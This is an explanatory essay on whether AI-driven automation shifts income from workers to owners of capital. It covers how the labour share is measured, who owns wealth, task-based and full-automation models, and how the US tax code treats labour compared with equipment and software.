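# Will the gains from AI go to capital? The case for regulation and redistribution

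## What does it mean for the gains from AI to go to capital?

Economists broadly divide a country's income into labour income and capital income. Labour income is the wages, salaries and benefits (such as employer contributions to health insurance) that people receive for working. Capital income is the profits, dividends, interest, rent and capital gains that people receive for owning things. The labour share is labour income as a percentage of the country's total income. Much of the rest goes to owners.

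Economists long took the labour share to be nearly constant. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the best-known American series, and its *Estimating the US labor share* shows that the share fell slowly in the second half of the twentieth century and faster after 2000, with similar falls in many other rich countries.

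Firms can now use AI for some of the work they used to pay people to do, and the wages they save may become profit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell considers the extreme case of full automation, in which machines can do essentially all paid work. He argues that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will then come to belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Milder versions of this concern assume only that owners will receive more of the growth than workers do.

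### Measuring the labour share

In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, DiSalvo and York break down each dollar of American income in the second quarter of 2026, when the economy was earning about $32.2 trillion a year. Employees received 50.4 cents, 41.5 in wages and salaries and 8.9 in benefits. Almost 17 cents went to owners as after-tax corporate profits, interest and rental income. Another 6.7 cents went to proprietors and partners, such as shopkeepers, farmers and consultants, who both own a business and work in it. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. Governments took most of the rest in sales and property taxes, tariffs and corporate income tax.

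Published labour shares differ because statisticians treat the pieces of that dollar differently. The headline BLS series covers the nonfarm business sector, about 75% of the economy, and leaves out farms, nonprofits and general government. Including government and nonprofits would raise the share, since most of the income they generate is pay.

Depreciation makes a larger difference. BLS divides pay by gross output, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out capital. Gross output suits the question of whether pay keeps up with productivity, but BLS suggests that net output, which subtracts that cost, may be a better base for measuring how people divide what they can consume. The choice matters for AI in particular because chips and software need replacing much sooner than buildings. In an economy that invests heavily in computing, the gross labour share may fall partly because replacement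 costs are rising.

Self-employed people's income combines pay for their work with a return on their capital. A plumber who owns her van, for example, earns both, but has no reason to record them separately. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, does not separate them either. BLS fills the gap by assuming that proprietors earn the same hourly pay as employees, and counts the rest of their income as a return on capital. This sometimes gives absurd results, such as a negative return on proprietors' capital for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987. Economists whom BLS cites attribute about a third of the decline in its labour share, in the period they studied, to this assumption. The OECD paper *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates* finds that a finer method, which matches each self-employed person to employees of the same sex, age group, industry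 and education, raises the US labour share by 2.5 percentage points.

Tax law also makes the corporate figures harder to interpret. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on business owners who changed their firms' legal form to pay less tax, and then took as profit what they had once taken as salary. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the labour share's decline to this relabelling.

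The result is that one quarter's economy yields several quite different labour shares:

| Measure, second quarter of 2026 | Income covered | Proprietors' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS headline series | Nonfarm business, gross | Partly labour, by assumption | 52.8% |
| DiSalvo and York, gross | Whole economy, gross | Not labour | 50.4% |
| DiSalvo and York, net | After depreciation and taxes | Not labour | 68.3% |
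| The same, with proprietors added | After depreciation and taxes | All labour | 77.4% |

The figure in the top row is the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the BLS release *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. DiSalvo and York object to the alarm over it. They have a good case about the level, since a labour share of 53% does not mean that owners receive the other 47%. By their count, capital receives between 22.6% and 31.7% of net income, depending on how much of proprietors' income is counted as capital income.

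DiSalvo and York's account of the trend is less persuasive. They say employees' share of net income rose from about 69% in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s and has since fallen back to 68.3%. But over the whole period, the share that unambiguously belongs to capital rose from about 13% to 22.6%, while proprietors' share fell from about 18% to 9.1%, largely because so many people left farming. DiSalvo and York themselves cite research suggesting that proprietors' income is mostly pay for work. If all of it counts as labour income, labour's share has fallen from about 87% to 77% instead of returning to its starting level.

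All these measures also leave out capital gains, because national accounts record income from current production. A shareholder whose AI stocks double in value becomes richer without any change in the labour share.

### Three claims that people run together

"Capital is winning" can mean that labour's share of income is falling, that real wages are falling, or that inequality between people is rising. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

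Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an income of $10 million a year, ignoring taxes and depreciation. Each worker earns $60,000, so the labour share is 60% and the owners receive $4 million. AI then raises output by a fifth, to $12 million at unchanged prices. Everyone keeps their job and gets a 5% raise, to $63,000. Wages now total $6.3 million, or 52.5% of income. The labour share has fallen by 7.5 percentage points and capital income has grown by 42.5%, while every worker can buy more than before.

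Recent American experience looks rather like this. Bernstein quotes the journalist Greg Ip's calculation that hourly wages, adjusted for inflation, have risen 3% since the end of 2019 and profits 50%. He also gives the arithmetic behind it, which holds approximately for small changes:

growth of the labour share = growth of hourly pay − inflation − growth of productivity

The labour share falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay, even if real pay is growing too. Real pay can also fall without changing the labour share, for example if a drought cuts both output and real pay by a tenth.

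"Inflation" in the formula means the rise in the prices of what businesses produce, but workers care about the prices of what they buy, which can rise at a different rate. From the early 1970s to the end of the century, American pay, adjusted for consumer prices, grew much more slowly than productivity, and BLS finds that the difference between the two price indexes accounts for virtually all of that gap. The falling labour share began to account for a large part of the gap only after 2000.

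Inequality between people is even less closely tied to the labour share. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income, so the labour share can hold steady, or rise, while the gap between top and bottom pay widens. A falling labour share also need not make people less equal. If each of the 100 workers in the example owned a hundredth of the capital, everyone's income would have risen from $100,000 to $120,000, however it was split between wages and profits. If ten of them owned all the capital instead, each of the ten would have received $460,000 before AI, nearly eight times as much as a worker without capital, and $633,000 afterwards, ten times as much.

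The labour share and income inequality can also diverge in practice. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that real median family income rose 7% between the 2022 and 2025 rounds of the *Survey of Consumer Finances* while the mean fell 6%, so income inequality narrowed slightly. Within a year of the 2025 survey, the headline labour share was at its record low.

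### Who owns the capital

Whether a falling labour share makes people more unequal therefore depends on who owns capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell gives an American Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. He estimates that if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

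The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* break household wealth down by group. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2025. The wealth column comes from Wealth in America's *Net worth percentile data*, which republishes the Federal Reserve's numbers. The shares column combines the Federal Reserve's series for the top 1%, the next 9%, the next 40% and the bottom half.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of corporate shares and mutual funds |
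|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 31.7% | about 50% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 29.4% | 11.6% |
| Bottom half | 2.5% | 1.1% |

If households receive dividends in proportion to these holdings, about 50 cents of each extra dollar of dividends goes to the richest 1% and about one cent to the poorer half of the country. A lost dollar of wages may come from anyone with a job, so a shift from wages to capital widens the gap between people. This effect has grown stronger since 2002, when the share of stocks held by households between the median and the top tenth peaked at 21.2%, almost twice what they hold now.

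In the 2025 survey, 56% of families owned stock in some form, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022, David Beren reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*. Most of the holdings are small, however. Among the 19% of families who owned shares directly, the median holding was $30,000, while a few very large portfolios raised the mean to $524,300.

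Pension wealth is spread far more evenly than the shares in the table, and the Federal Reserve counts it separately. In a defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), the worker owns the investments and bears their gains and losses. The 99th to 99.9th percentiles held 10.6% of this wealth in early 2026 and the top 0.1% held another 1.2%, so the richest 1% had about 12% of it, compared with half of the shares that households hold outside pension plans. For defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement, the corresponding figures were 5.0% and 1.6%. But these pensions give workers only a weak claim on AI profits, because a retired teacher generally receives only what her contract specifies, even if the pension fund's investments soar.

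A home is the main wealth of many middle- and working-class families, and it yields a kind of capital income. DiSalvo and York note that 3.6 of the 17 cents that go to capital are "imputed rent", the estimated value to homeowners of living in their own houses. Trammell points out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But an ordinary house plays no part in making chips, robots or electricity, so its owner has little reason to expect a larger income from it when machines become more productive.

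The firms best placed to gain from AI may have the narrowest ownership. Many young AI companies are private, so founders, early employees and large investors can buy in, but most savers can invest only indirectly, through listed companies that hold stakes in them. According to Trammell's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Any snapshot of who owns wealth partly reflects age. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over have become the wealthiest in America, helped by the stock market, while the youngest families' wealth has declined. Some people own little today because they are young. In the past, young people could expect to build wealth by saving from their wages, but that will be harder if AI reduces wages.

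### The argument in five premises

The case for regulation and redistribution starts with a claim about technology and ends with a recommendation for governments. It can hold even if real wages do not fall, but it depends on each of the following steps, and a person can reasonably doubt any of them.

1. AI does paid tasks more cheaply than people do. The cost has to include computing, energy, supervision and the repair of mistakes, and the tasks have to make up a substantial part of what firms now pay for. A doubter may expect AI mostly to assist workers instead of replacing them.

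2. The saving goes to owners. A firm whose costs fall can also cut its prices, which benefits customers, or raise the pay of the workers it keeps. The premise is that shareholders keep most of the money, whether they own the firms that use AI or the firms that supply it.

3. Ownership is concentrated, and stays so. The present figures are not much in dispute. A doubter would look to pensions, or to wider share ownership in future, to spread the returns.

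4. Market forces do not reverse this soon. Cheaper production can raise demand for the work that people still do, new tasks can appear, and competition can wear profits down. The premise allows for all of this but holds that it will be too weak, or will take too large a part of a working life to arrive.

5. Policy can correct the outcome at acceptable cost. Taxes, shared ownership, shorter hours and wage floors would have to reach the people who lose, without giving up more in investment, jobs and growth than they are worth. Someone can accept the other four premises and still reject this one, believing that the problem is real and that the available remedies would make it worse.

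## How does labour-saving AI change the split between wages and capital income?

Economists usually study automation by dividing production into tasks rather than jobs. To settle a claim, for example, an insurer has to receive it, check it against the policy, telephone the customer, decide and pay. Software may take over the checking and leave the telephone call to a person. Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the standard version of this approach and set it out in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of it to study European public finances, and a few lines of the paper's algebra are enough to show what happens to wages and profits.

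### The task model

Suppose production needs many tasks, all of them essential, and firms spend the same amount on each. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas technology. When one task gets cheaper, firms buy proportionately more of it, so their spending on it stays the same. Machines or software can do a share *I* of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. When people and machines can both do a task, firms choose whichever costs less.

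The labour share follows at once. If machines do 40% of the tasks and every task takes an equal slice of spending, then 40% of income goes to the owners of machines and 60% to workers:

labour share = 1 − *I*

The wage takes one more step. Competition pushes the price of the product down to what it costs to make, and that cost depends on what machines and workers each cost per task. Set the price at 1, and let *c* be the cost of having a machine do one unit of a task. Then

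*c*^*I* × wage^(1 − *I*) = 1, so wage = (1/*c*)^(*I*/(1 − *I*))

With *c* at 0.80 and *I* at 0.40, the wage is 1.25^(2/3), or 1.16. A worker costs 1.16 for a task that a machine does for 0.80, so firms automate whatever they can. If the economy has one unit of labour, total wages are also 1.16. Wages are 60% of output, so output is 1.93.

Suppose AI now raises *I* from 0.40 to 0.45. The outcome depends on whether the supply of capital can grow to provide machines for the extra tasks. In one case, investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old price. In the other, the amount of capital is fixed, and *c* rises until firms want no more than the existing amount.

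| | Before | After, capital freely supplied | After, capital stock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by capital | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Capital cost per task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Output | 1.934 | 2.182 (+13%) | 1.960 (+1%) |
| Wage | 1.160 | 1.200 (+3%) | 1.078 (−7%) |
| Capital income | 0.774 | 0.982 (+27%) | 0.882 (+14%) |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 55% |

With one unit of labour, the wage equals the labour share multiplied by output. In both cases the labour share falls from 60% to 55%, which on its own would cut the wage by 8.3% (the displacement effect). Higher output raises the wage (the productivity effect), and output must grow by 9.1% to offset the cut. It grows by 12.8% when capital is freely available, so the wage rises, but by only 1.4% when the capital stock is fixed, so the wage falls.

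The gap comes from how much capital is available. When capital is freely available, investors supply 27% more of it. When the stock is fixed, firms have to move machines from tasks they automated earlier, so each automated task gets 11% less capital. Firms bid against one another for the machines, which raises the cost per task to 0.91. The same number of workers are spread over fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets 9% more labour. The saving from replacing a worker falls from 31% to 15%.

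Owners of capital gain in both cases. In the first, capital income rises 27% because there is 27% more capital. Each machine earns the same as before, and somebody had to save to pay for the new ones. In the second, the 14% rise is a windfall on capital that people already owned. The 13% growth in output also overstates the gain in the first case, because 84% of the extra income goes to capital and part of that only replaces worn-out equipment. If foreigners finance all the new capital, as might happen in European countries that rent their AI from abroad, residents gain only through the 3% rise in wages.

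Bastani and colleagues suggest treating a fixed capital stock as the short run and freely supplied capital as the long run. They find the same pattern with European data. When automation rises by five percentage points in the market sector and half as much in public services, wages are 2.8% higher with freely supplied capital and 9% to 10% lower with a fixed stock. Long-run wages may be lower than this suggests, since many countries automating at once would compete for the same equipment and could drive up its price everywhere.

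New tasks, meaning jobs for people that did not exist before, have the opposite effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that they always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, just as automation always lowers the labour share. In the example, if new human work drew spending evenly from all the existing tasks, it would have to take 11% of all spending to bring the labour share back from 55% to 60%. That is a lot of new work to offset five percentage points of automation, although economies have created new tasks after earlier waves of it.

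### So-so automation

The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves, but the displacement effect doesn't, so a technology that is barely cheaper than the worker does the most harm to wages for the least gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies". Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* gives as examples automated telephone menus and self-checkout tills, where the customer does the cashier's work. Acemoglu says such devices "just reduce their costs a little bit but don't increase productivity by much", so firms have no reason to hire more people or pay them more.

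In the task model, with the capital stock fixed and *I* rising from 0.40 to 0.45 as before, the machine would have to start out about 84% cheaper than the worker for the wage not to fall. If it starts out 20% cheaper rather than 31%, output grows by only 0.6% and the wage falls by 7.8%, close to the full displacement effect. If it starts out less than about 18% cheaper, its cost advantage disappears before firms have automated all the extra tasks, and people keep doing some of them.

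So-so automation is less harmful to workers when capital is freely available, but it still does little for them. With a machine that is only 2% cheaper, output grows by about 9% and the wage by 0.2%. Nearly all the growth goes to pay for the extra machines.

Whether AI is a so-so technology depends on how much it saves in labour costs. Acemoglu estimates that AI cuts these costs by about 27% on average in the tasks it affects. In the fixed-stock example, a saving of that size would lower the wage by about 7%. But his estimate rests on experiments in which AI assisted workers. Software that does the whole task alone could save far more, at least where nobody has to check its output. A large enough saving would raise wages even before investors had built any new capital.

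### Different workers, different wages

A single wage hides differences between workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides them into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes translators, customer-service staff and routine coders. The second group, which includes nurses, teachers and many managers, works alongside AI but cannot be replaced by it. The third group, which includes machine-learning engineers, builds AI. As AI becomes more productive, the first group's wages fall outright, because the price of AI limits what employers will pay them. The second group's wages grow in line with the economy, and the third group's grow faster.

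This model is also a reason to doubt that savings go to owners. It assumes that AI is made entirely by people, with no chips or data centres, so all income is wages when AI firms compete. The income that the translators lose goes to other workers. Owners receive a share only if one firm controls AI and can charge more than it costs to make. A monopolist sells less AI than competing firms would, so AI displaces fewer workers and their wages fall by less, but total output is also smaller.

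Jackson and Kanik leave out the physical capital that AI needs, so their model cannot be used to estimate how much the owners of that capital will receive. It does show that replacing workers is not enough to enrich shareholders. The money goes to whoever controls something scarce, whether a chip factory, a dominant AI model or a rare skill. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that most of the profits from past technologies went to people who owned things that the technologies made more useful. Railways, for example, enriched the people who traded the goods they carried more than the people who built the lines. Labour-saving AI can therefore enrich capital owners as a whole without enriching AI companies.

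### Why accumulating capital has raised wages

Besides automating tasks that people do, firms can buy more machines for tasks that machines already do. This usually helps workers. In the task model, doubling the capital stock while *I* stays at 0.40 raises wages by 32% and leaves the labour share at 60%.

Whether capital accumulation changes the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

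If an economy with a labour share of 60% doubles its capital per worker, the effect on that share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, the return on each machine falls so steeply relative to wages that the labour share rises to 75%. At an elasticity of 1 the share stays at 60%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. Wages rise in all three cases, but in the third they grow more slowly than the income of the people who own the machines.

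As long as production needs both labour and capital, each extra unit of capital is worth less than the last (a carpenter has little use for a third hammer), and labour becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel argue that this has held back inequality for centuries. When one rich family saves more, its own income rises, but it lowers the return on everyone else's capital and raises wages. If all rich families save more, their combined income can fall. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued the opposite, that capital replaces labour easily enough for accumulation to raise capital's share of income.

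The evidence mostly goes against Piketty on this point. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. For example, if an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

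These estimates offer limited reassurance about AI because they measure how firms respond when existing kinds of machines become cheaper or more plentiful, not what happens when machines become able to do new things. In the task model, the elasticity is 1, too low for accumulation alone to raise capital's share, yet the labour share still fell by five points because *I* rose. Bastani and colleagues show that, when capital is freely supplied, automating more tasks in the market sector lowers that sector's labour share whatever the elasticity between tasks.

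### Full automation

As *I* approaches 1, the economy approaches full automation and the simple wage formula stops being useful, because the wage it gives tends to infinity. The formula assumes that people retain some essential task, which becomes more valuable as *I* rises. A model of full automation has to drop this assumption.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and that computing power, or "compute", grows without limit. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines. He divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can keep growing with a fixed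 amount of "supplementary" work, which might include crafts or hospitality.

In this model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they cost less than the compute that would replace them. Labour and compute become interchangeable, and a worker's wage settles at or below the value of the compute needed to do her work.

Suppose the whole workforce can do as much work as 100 units of compute. With 100 units installed, workers earn half of all income. With 900 units they earn a tenth, and with 9,900 units a hundredth. Output grows fiftyfold between the first case and the last while wages stay the same, so the labour share falls towards zero as compute is added.

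Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and go on producing as before, for at least the old wage. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo accepts that it fails if workers also need land or energy, which the AGI economy would compete for. The fixed-stock example shows the same weakness. Workers there could not return to their old tools, because the tools now cost more to rent. Wages fell by 7%, while total income rose by 1%.

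No one knows how close such an economy is. Restrepo quotes a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 8,000 times the computers' capacity. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, labour would keep almost all income for some time after AGI arrived. But computing capacity has been growing quickly, and software may need far less of it than a brain does.

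The assumption that compute grows without limit needs separate justification, because it depends on investors continuing to pay for it (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). They add capital only while its return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. If AI chips lose 30% of their value every year because better ones replace them, the next chip has to earn at least 33% a year. The labour share can fall to zero only if returns never drop below that minimum, however much capital investors add. If they do, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

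Albrecht is right that capital's share of income can rise and still be far below 100%. But obsolescence may limit that rise less than he suggests. Chips lose value largely because new ones do the same work for less money, which also makes the next unit of compute cheaper to buy. And the case for redistribution would matter even if capital received less than all income. With ownership as concentrated as it is today, an economy that paid 70% of its income to capital would be extremely unequal.

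### How ownership could become more concentrated

Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay that full automation would also widen existing gaps in wealth. Their definition of full automation is weaker than Restrepo's. It requires that capital be abundant and that every good either be automatable or have a machine-made alternative that people find reasonably close. People could still have jobs under this definition, even very well-paid ones.

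Under those conditions, more saving by the rich no longer pushes returns down and wages up. Trammell and Patel think income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. In practice, they do not expect it to settle, because rich people tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns.

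Small differences in saving and returns compound over time. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year, but one saves 80% of its income and the other 40%. After 50 years the first family is 6.6 times as rich as the second. If the first family also earns 12% instead of 10%, it is nearly 14 times as rich. Families have always differed in these ways, but the children of the family that saved less could once earn a living from their labour. Under full automation, wages would be a small part of income.

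The rich can earn higher returns partly because good investment advice has fixed costs that are trivial for a large fortune but prohibitive for a small one. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. Private markets also favour large investors. Young firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and much of their value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. Only large investors can afford to have experts examine it. Companies may also have less reason to list their shares if ordinary savers have little money to invest.

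New entrepreneurs have helped to limit the concentration of wealth, because some of the largest new fortunes have gone to people who did not inherit one. Trammell and Patel expect that to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. Similarly, poorer countries have grown quickly by combining imported machines with underused labour, but that labour would no longer give them an advantage.

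The reasoning about saving is sound, but the claim about returns is more of a forecast. AI could make expert investment advice almost free and help small savers pool their money or judge a private company. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this, and say the outcome depends on whether financial technology improves faster than private ownership spreads. They think the gap in returns is unlikely to close entirely. Even if it did, the difference in saving would be enough to widen wealth inequality, unless governments intervened with something like the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose.

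### Will labour remain a bottleneck?

The main objection is that the economy may continue to need some work that only people can do. As everything else becomes cheap, that work becomes relatively expensive and can take up more of what people spend. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that the cost of services such as schools and hospitals would keep rising because their productivity grows slowly. Trammell and Patel agree that if AI left labour as a bottleneck for some important goods, the labour share could rise.

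Labour's share of income could also collapse, depending on how readily people switch between machine-made goods and human services. Suppose people spend half their money on each, and the price of machine-made goods falls by 90% relative to that of human services. Human services will then take 76% of spending if the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 9% if they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, because people will buy so many more machine-made goods.

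For the services that governments usually pay for, the evidence favours the first case. Bastani and colleagues use estimates for 17 European countries that put the elasticity between public services and private consumption at 0.60 to 0.74. But the Baumol effect they find is tiny. In their main scenario, with freely supplied capital, automation directly lowers the labour share by about 4.5 percentage points. The share of spending that goes to public services, which are much more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy, rises by less than 0.1 points because their relative cost rises by only 1.5%. The effect would be larger if people wanted proportionately more health care and education as they grew richer, which their model rules out, or if AI made other goods much cheaper. Over a few years of moderate automation, it would do little to protect the labour share.

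A stronger claim is that a bottleneck would protect labour even in the long run. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, supposing that some essential physical task remains impossible to automate however much compute there is. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. If physical work receives a fixed 20% of spending, workers will always receive 20% of income, and their wages will grow as fast as the economy. In Restrepo's original model, workers never earn more than it would cost to replace them.

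The 20% comes from assuming another Cobb-Douglas technology. If physical and mental work are worse substitutes than Cobb-Douglas implies, the labour share heads towards 100% as mental work becomes abundant, and if they are better substitutes it heads towards zero. The more important assumption is that the task is impossible to automate, rather than just difficult. If labour keeps even a small fixed share of an economy that grows without limit, wages grow without limit too. Trammell and Patel point out that the reward for building a machine to replace the worker then also grows without limit. A robot plumber that costs $1 million a year is a bad investment while plumbers earn $70,000, but would be an excellent one if they earned $5 million.

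The tasks most likely to be impossible to automate may be those where customers want a human being. A robot can play a violin sonata, but it cannot satisfy an audience that wants a human performer. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive good alternatives. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. In some cases people surely would. But for the labour share to hold up, people would have to keep spending a substantial part of their growing incomes on human company, care and performance, even as the machine versions got better and cheaper.

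New tasks raise the labour share if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. While AI still has large gaps in what it can do, it is reasonable to expect people to find such work, as they have before. Under full automation, however, a machine could do a new task as soon as somebody thought of it. New tasks can therefore support the labour share in the long run only if full automation does not arrive, or if customers want a person to do many of them.

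A bottleneck also helps only the people who can do the scarce work. If AI replaces translators and leaves a shortage of electricians, the labour share may hold steady while the translators lose most of their income. Restrepo finds that the path to AGI is gradual if scarce compute limits automation, because firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, which gives workers time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, the path is jagged. A breakthrough can automate a task almost immediately and cut the pay of everyone who did it, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large but temporary premiums.

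## Why might firms automate more than is good for society?

Automation can shift income from workers to owners even when markets work perfectly. Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task and a machine costs $80. If those prices reflect what the economy gives up to use each, automating the task raises total income, and the only question left is who receives it. Many economists therefore recommend letting firms automate freely and sharing the proceeds afterwards through taxes and benefits.

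That advice depends on prices reflecting costs to society. If taxes or other distortions make a worker cost her employer more than her work costs society, some automation will save firms money without making the country any richer. Discouraging that automation could raise total income as well as wages.

### How the US taxes labour and machines

The tax code may distort firms' decisions to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective American tax is about 25.5% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. They define the effective tax as the percentage gap between what one more unit of labour or capital earns before tax and what the worker or investor keeps.

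For labour, they add the 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10%, the rate for people below the top 5% of earners. They also adjust for benefits such as health insurance, because workers value a dollar of these at only about 65 cents. Counting the welfare payments that people lose when they take a job raises the tax on labour to 33.5%.

For capital, they ask how much a new investment has to earn before tax to leave the investor with the going rate of return. The answer depends on the legal form of the business, whether it borrows or uses its owners' money, and above all how quickly it can deduct the purchase from its taxable income. Suppose a company that pays 21% corporate tax buys a $1,000 machine. If it can deduct the whole price at once (full expensing), its tax bill falls by $210, so the machine costs it $790. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns.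 In effect, the government has paid 21% of the price for 21% of the return, so a machine that only just repays its cost bears no corporate tax. A company that borrows the money can also deduct the interest, which can turn the tax into a small subsidy. The remaining tax is mostly the personal tax that shareholders and lenders pay, and many of them, such as pension funds, pay none.

The tax on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and more generous deductions account for about half of that fall. The 5% figure applies to the rules after the 2017 tax reform, which introduced full expensing for a few years. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) reports that Congress made full expensing permanent in 2025.

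### How much extra automation results

Unequal taxes are not necessarily a mistake. A government that needs revenue does less damage by taxing whatever shrinks least in response, and economists express this as a rule:

tax rate / (1 − tax rate) = *m* / elasticity of supply

The elasticity of supply measures how much more people work or save when they keep more of the proceeds. The more revenue the government needs, the larger *m* is. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour. With *m* at 0.236, the value their results imply, the rule gives a tax of about 27% on capital and 25% on labour.

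They then reduce the tax on labour to correct a second problem. People who lose their jobs typically earn 5% to 25% less for years afterwards, which suggests that jobs pay more than workers could get elsewhere and that firms therefore employ too few people. Using the midpoint of 15%, they calculate that the best tax rate on labour is 18.2%, which is lower than their best rate on capital. The actual tax system taxes labour more than capital.

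Moving from the 10% capital tax of the 2010s to the best rates would lead firms to automate 4.1% fewer tasks. Employment would rise by 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The employment effect is large, but the tax code seems to matter much less for the labour share, which by their measure fell by seven percentage points between 1980 and 2017.

They would prefer to tax capital more, for example by cutting back the deductions, and to tax labour less. Automation would then need no separate tax. If Congress will not do this, they recommend a tax that makes automating a task worthwhile only when it cuts the cost by more than about 10%. In their model, this tax raises employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 percentage points. Output falls by only 0.1%, because the tasks the tax leaves to workers are those where so-so automation would have saved little.

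They also compare ways of spending the same public money. The capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1%, at a cost of about $163,000 per job. A payroll tax cut would have raised employment by 3.6%, at $46,000 per job, partly by making firms less eager to automate.

### Objections to the estimates

Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, and Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, argue that full expensing does not favour machines over workers, because firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them. They are right about the deduction, which leaves the payroll tax as the main difference. Michel argues that workers bear that tax through lower take-home pay, so it does not make them more expensive to employ. But that holds only if people would work just as much for less money. With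 the labour supply elasticity of 0.7 that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, a 10% rise in take-home pay would increase the supply of labour by about 7%, so employers would bear part of the tax.

The 5% figure also applies only to an investment that barely pays for itself, so it doesn't measure the share of AI profits that the government collects. Watson stresses that profits above that level remain taxable under full expensing. Michel cites estimates of average tax rates on investment that mostly fall between the mid-20s and mid-30s, compared with a US Treasury estimate of 17% for federal taxes on labour. The low rate is the relevant one for a firm deciding whether to automate one more task at a small saving, but a company that makes large profits from AI will pay a rate closer to those averages.

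The low rate may be an underestimate. In a comment published with the study, the economist Eric Zwick points out that taking deductions early reduces tax receipts now and increases them later. Acemoglu and his co-authors based their corporate tax rate on receipts, so they may have counted some postponed tax as tax that companies never pay.

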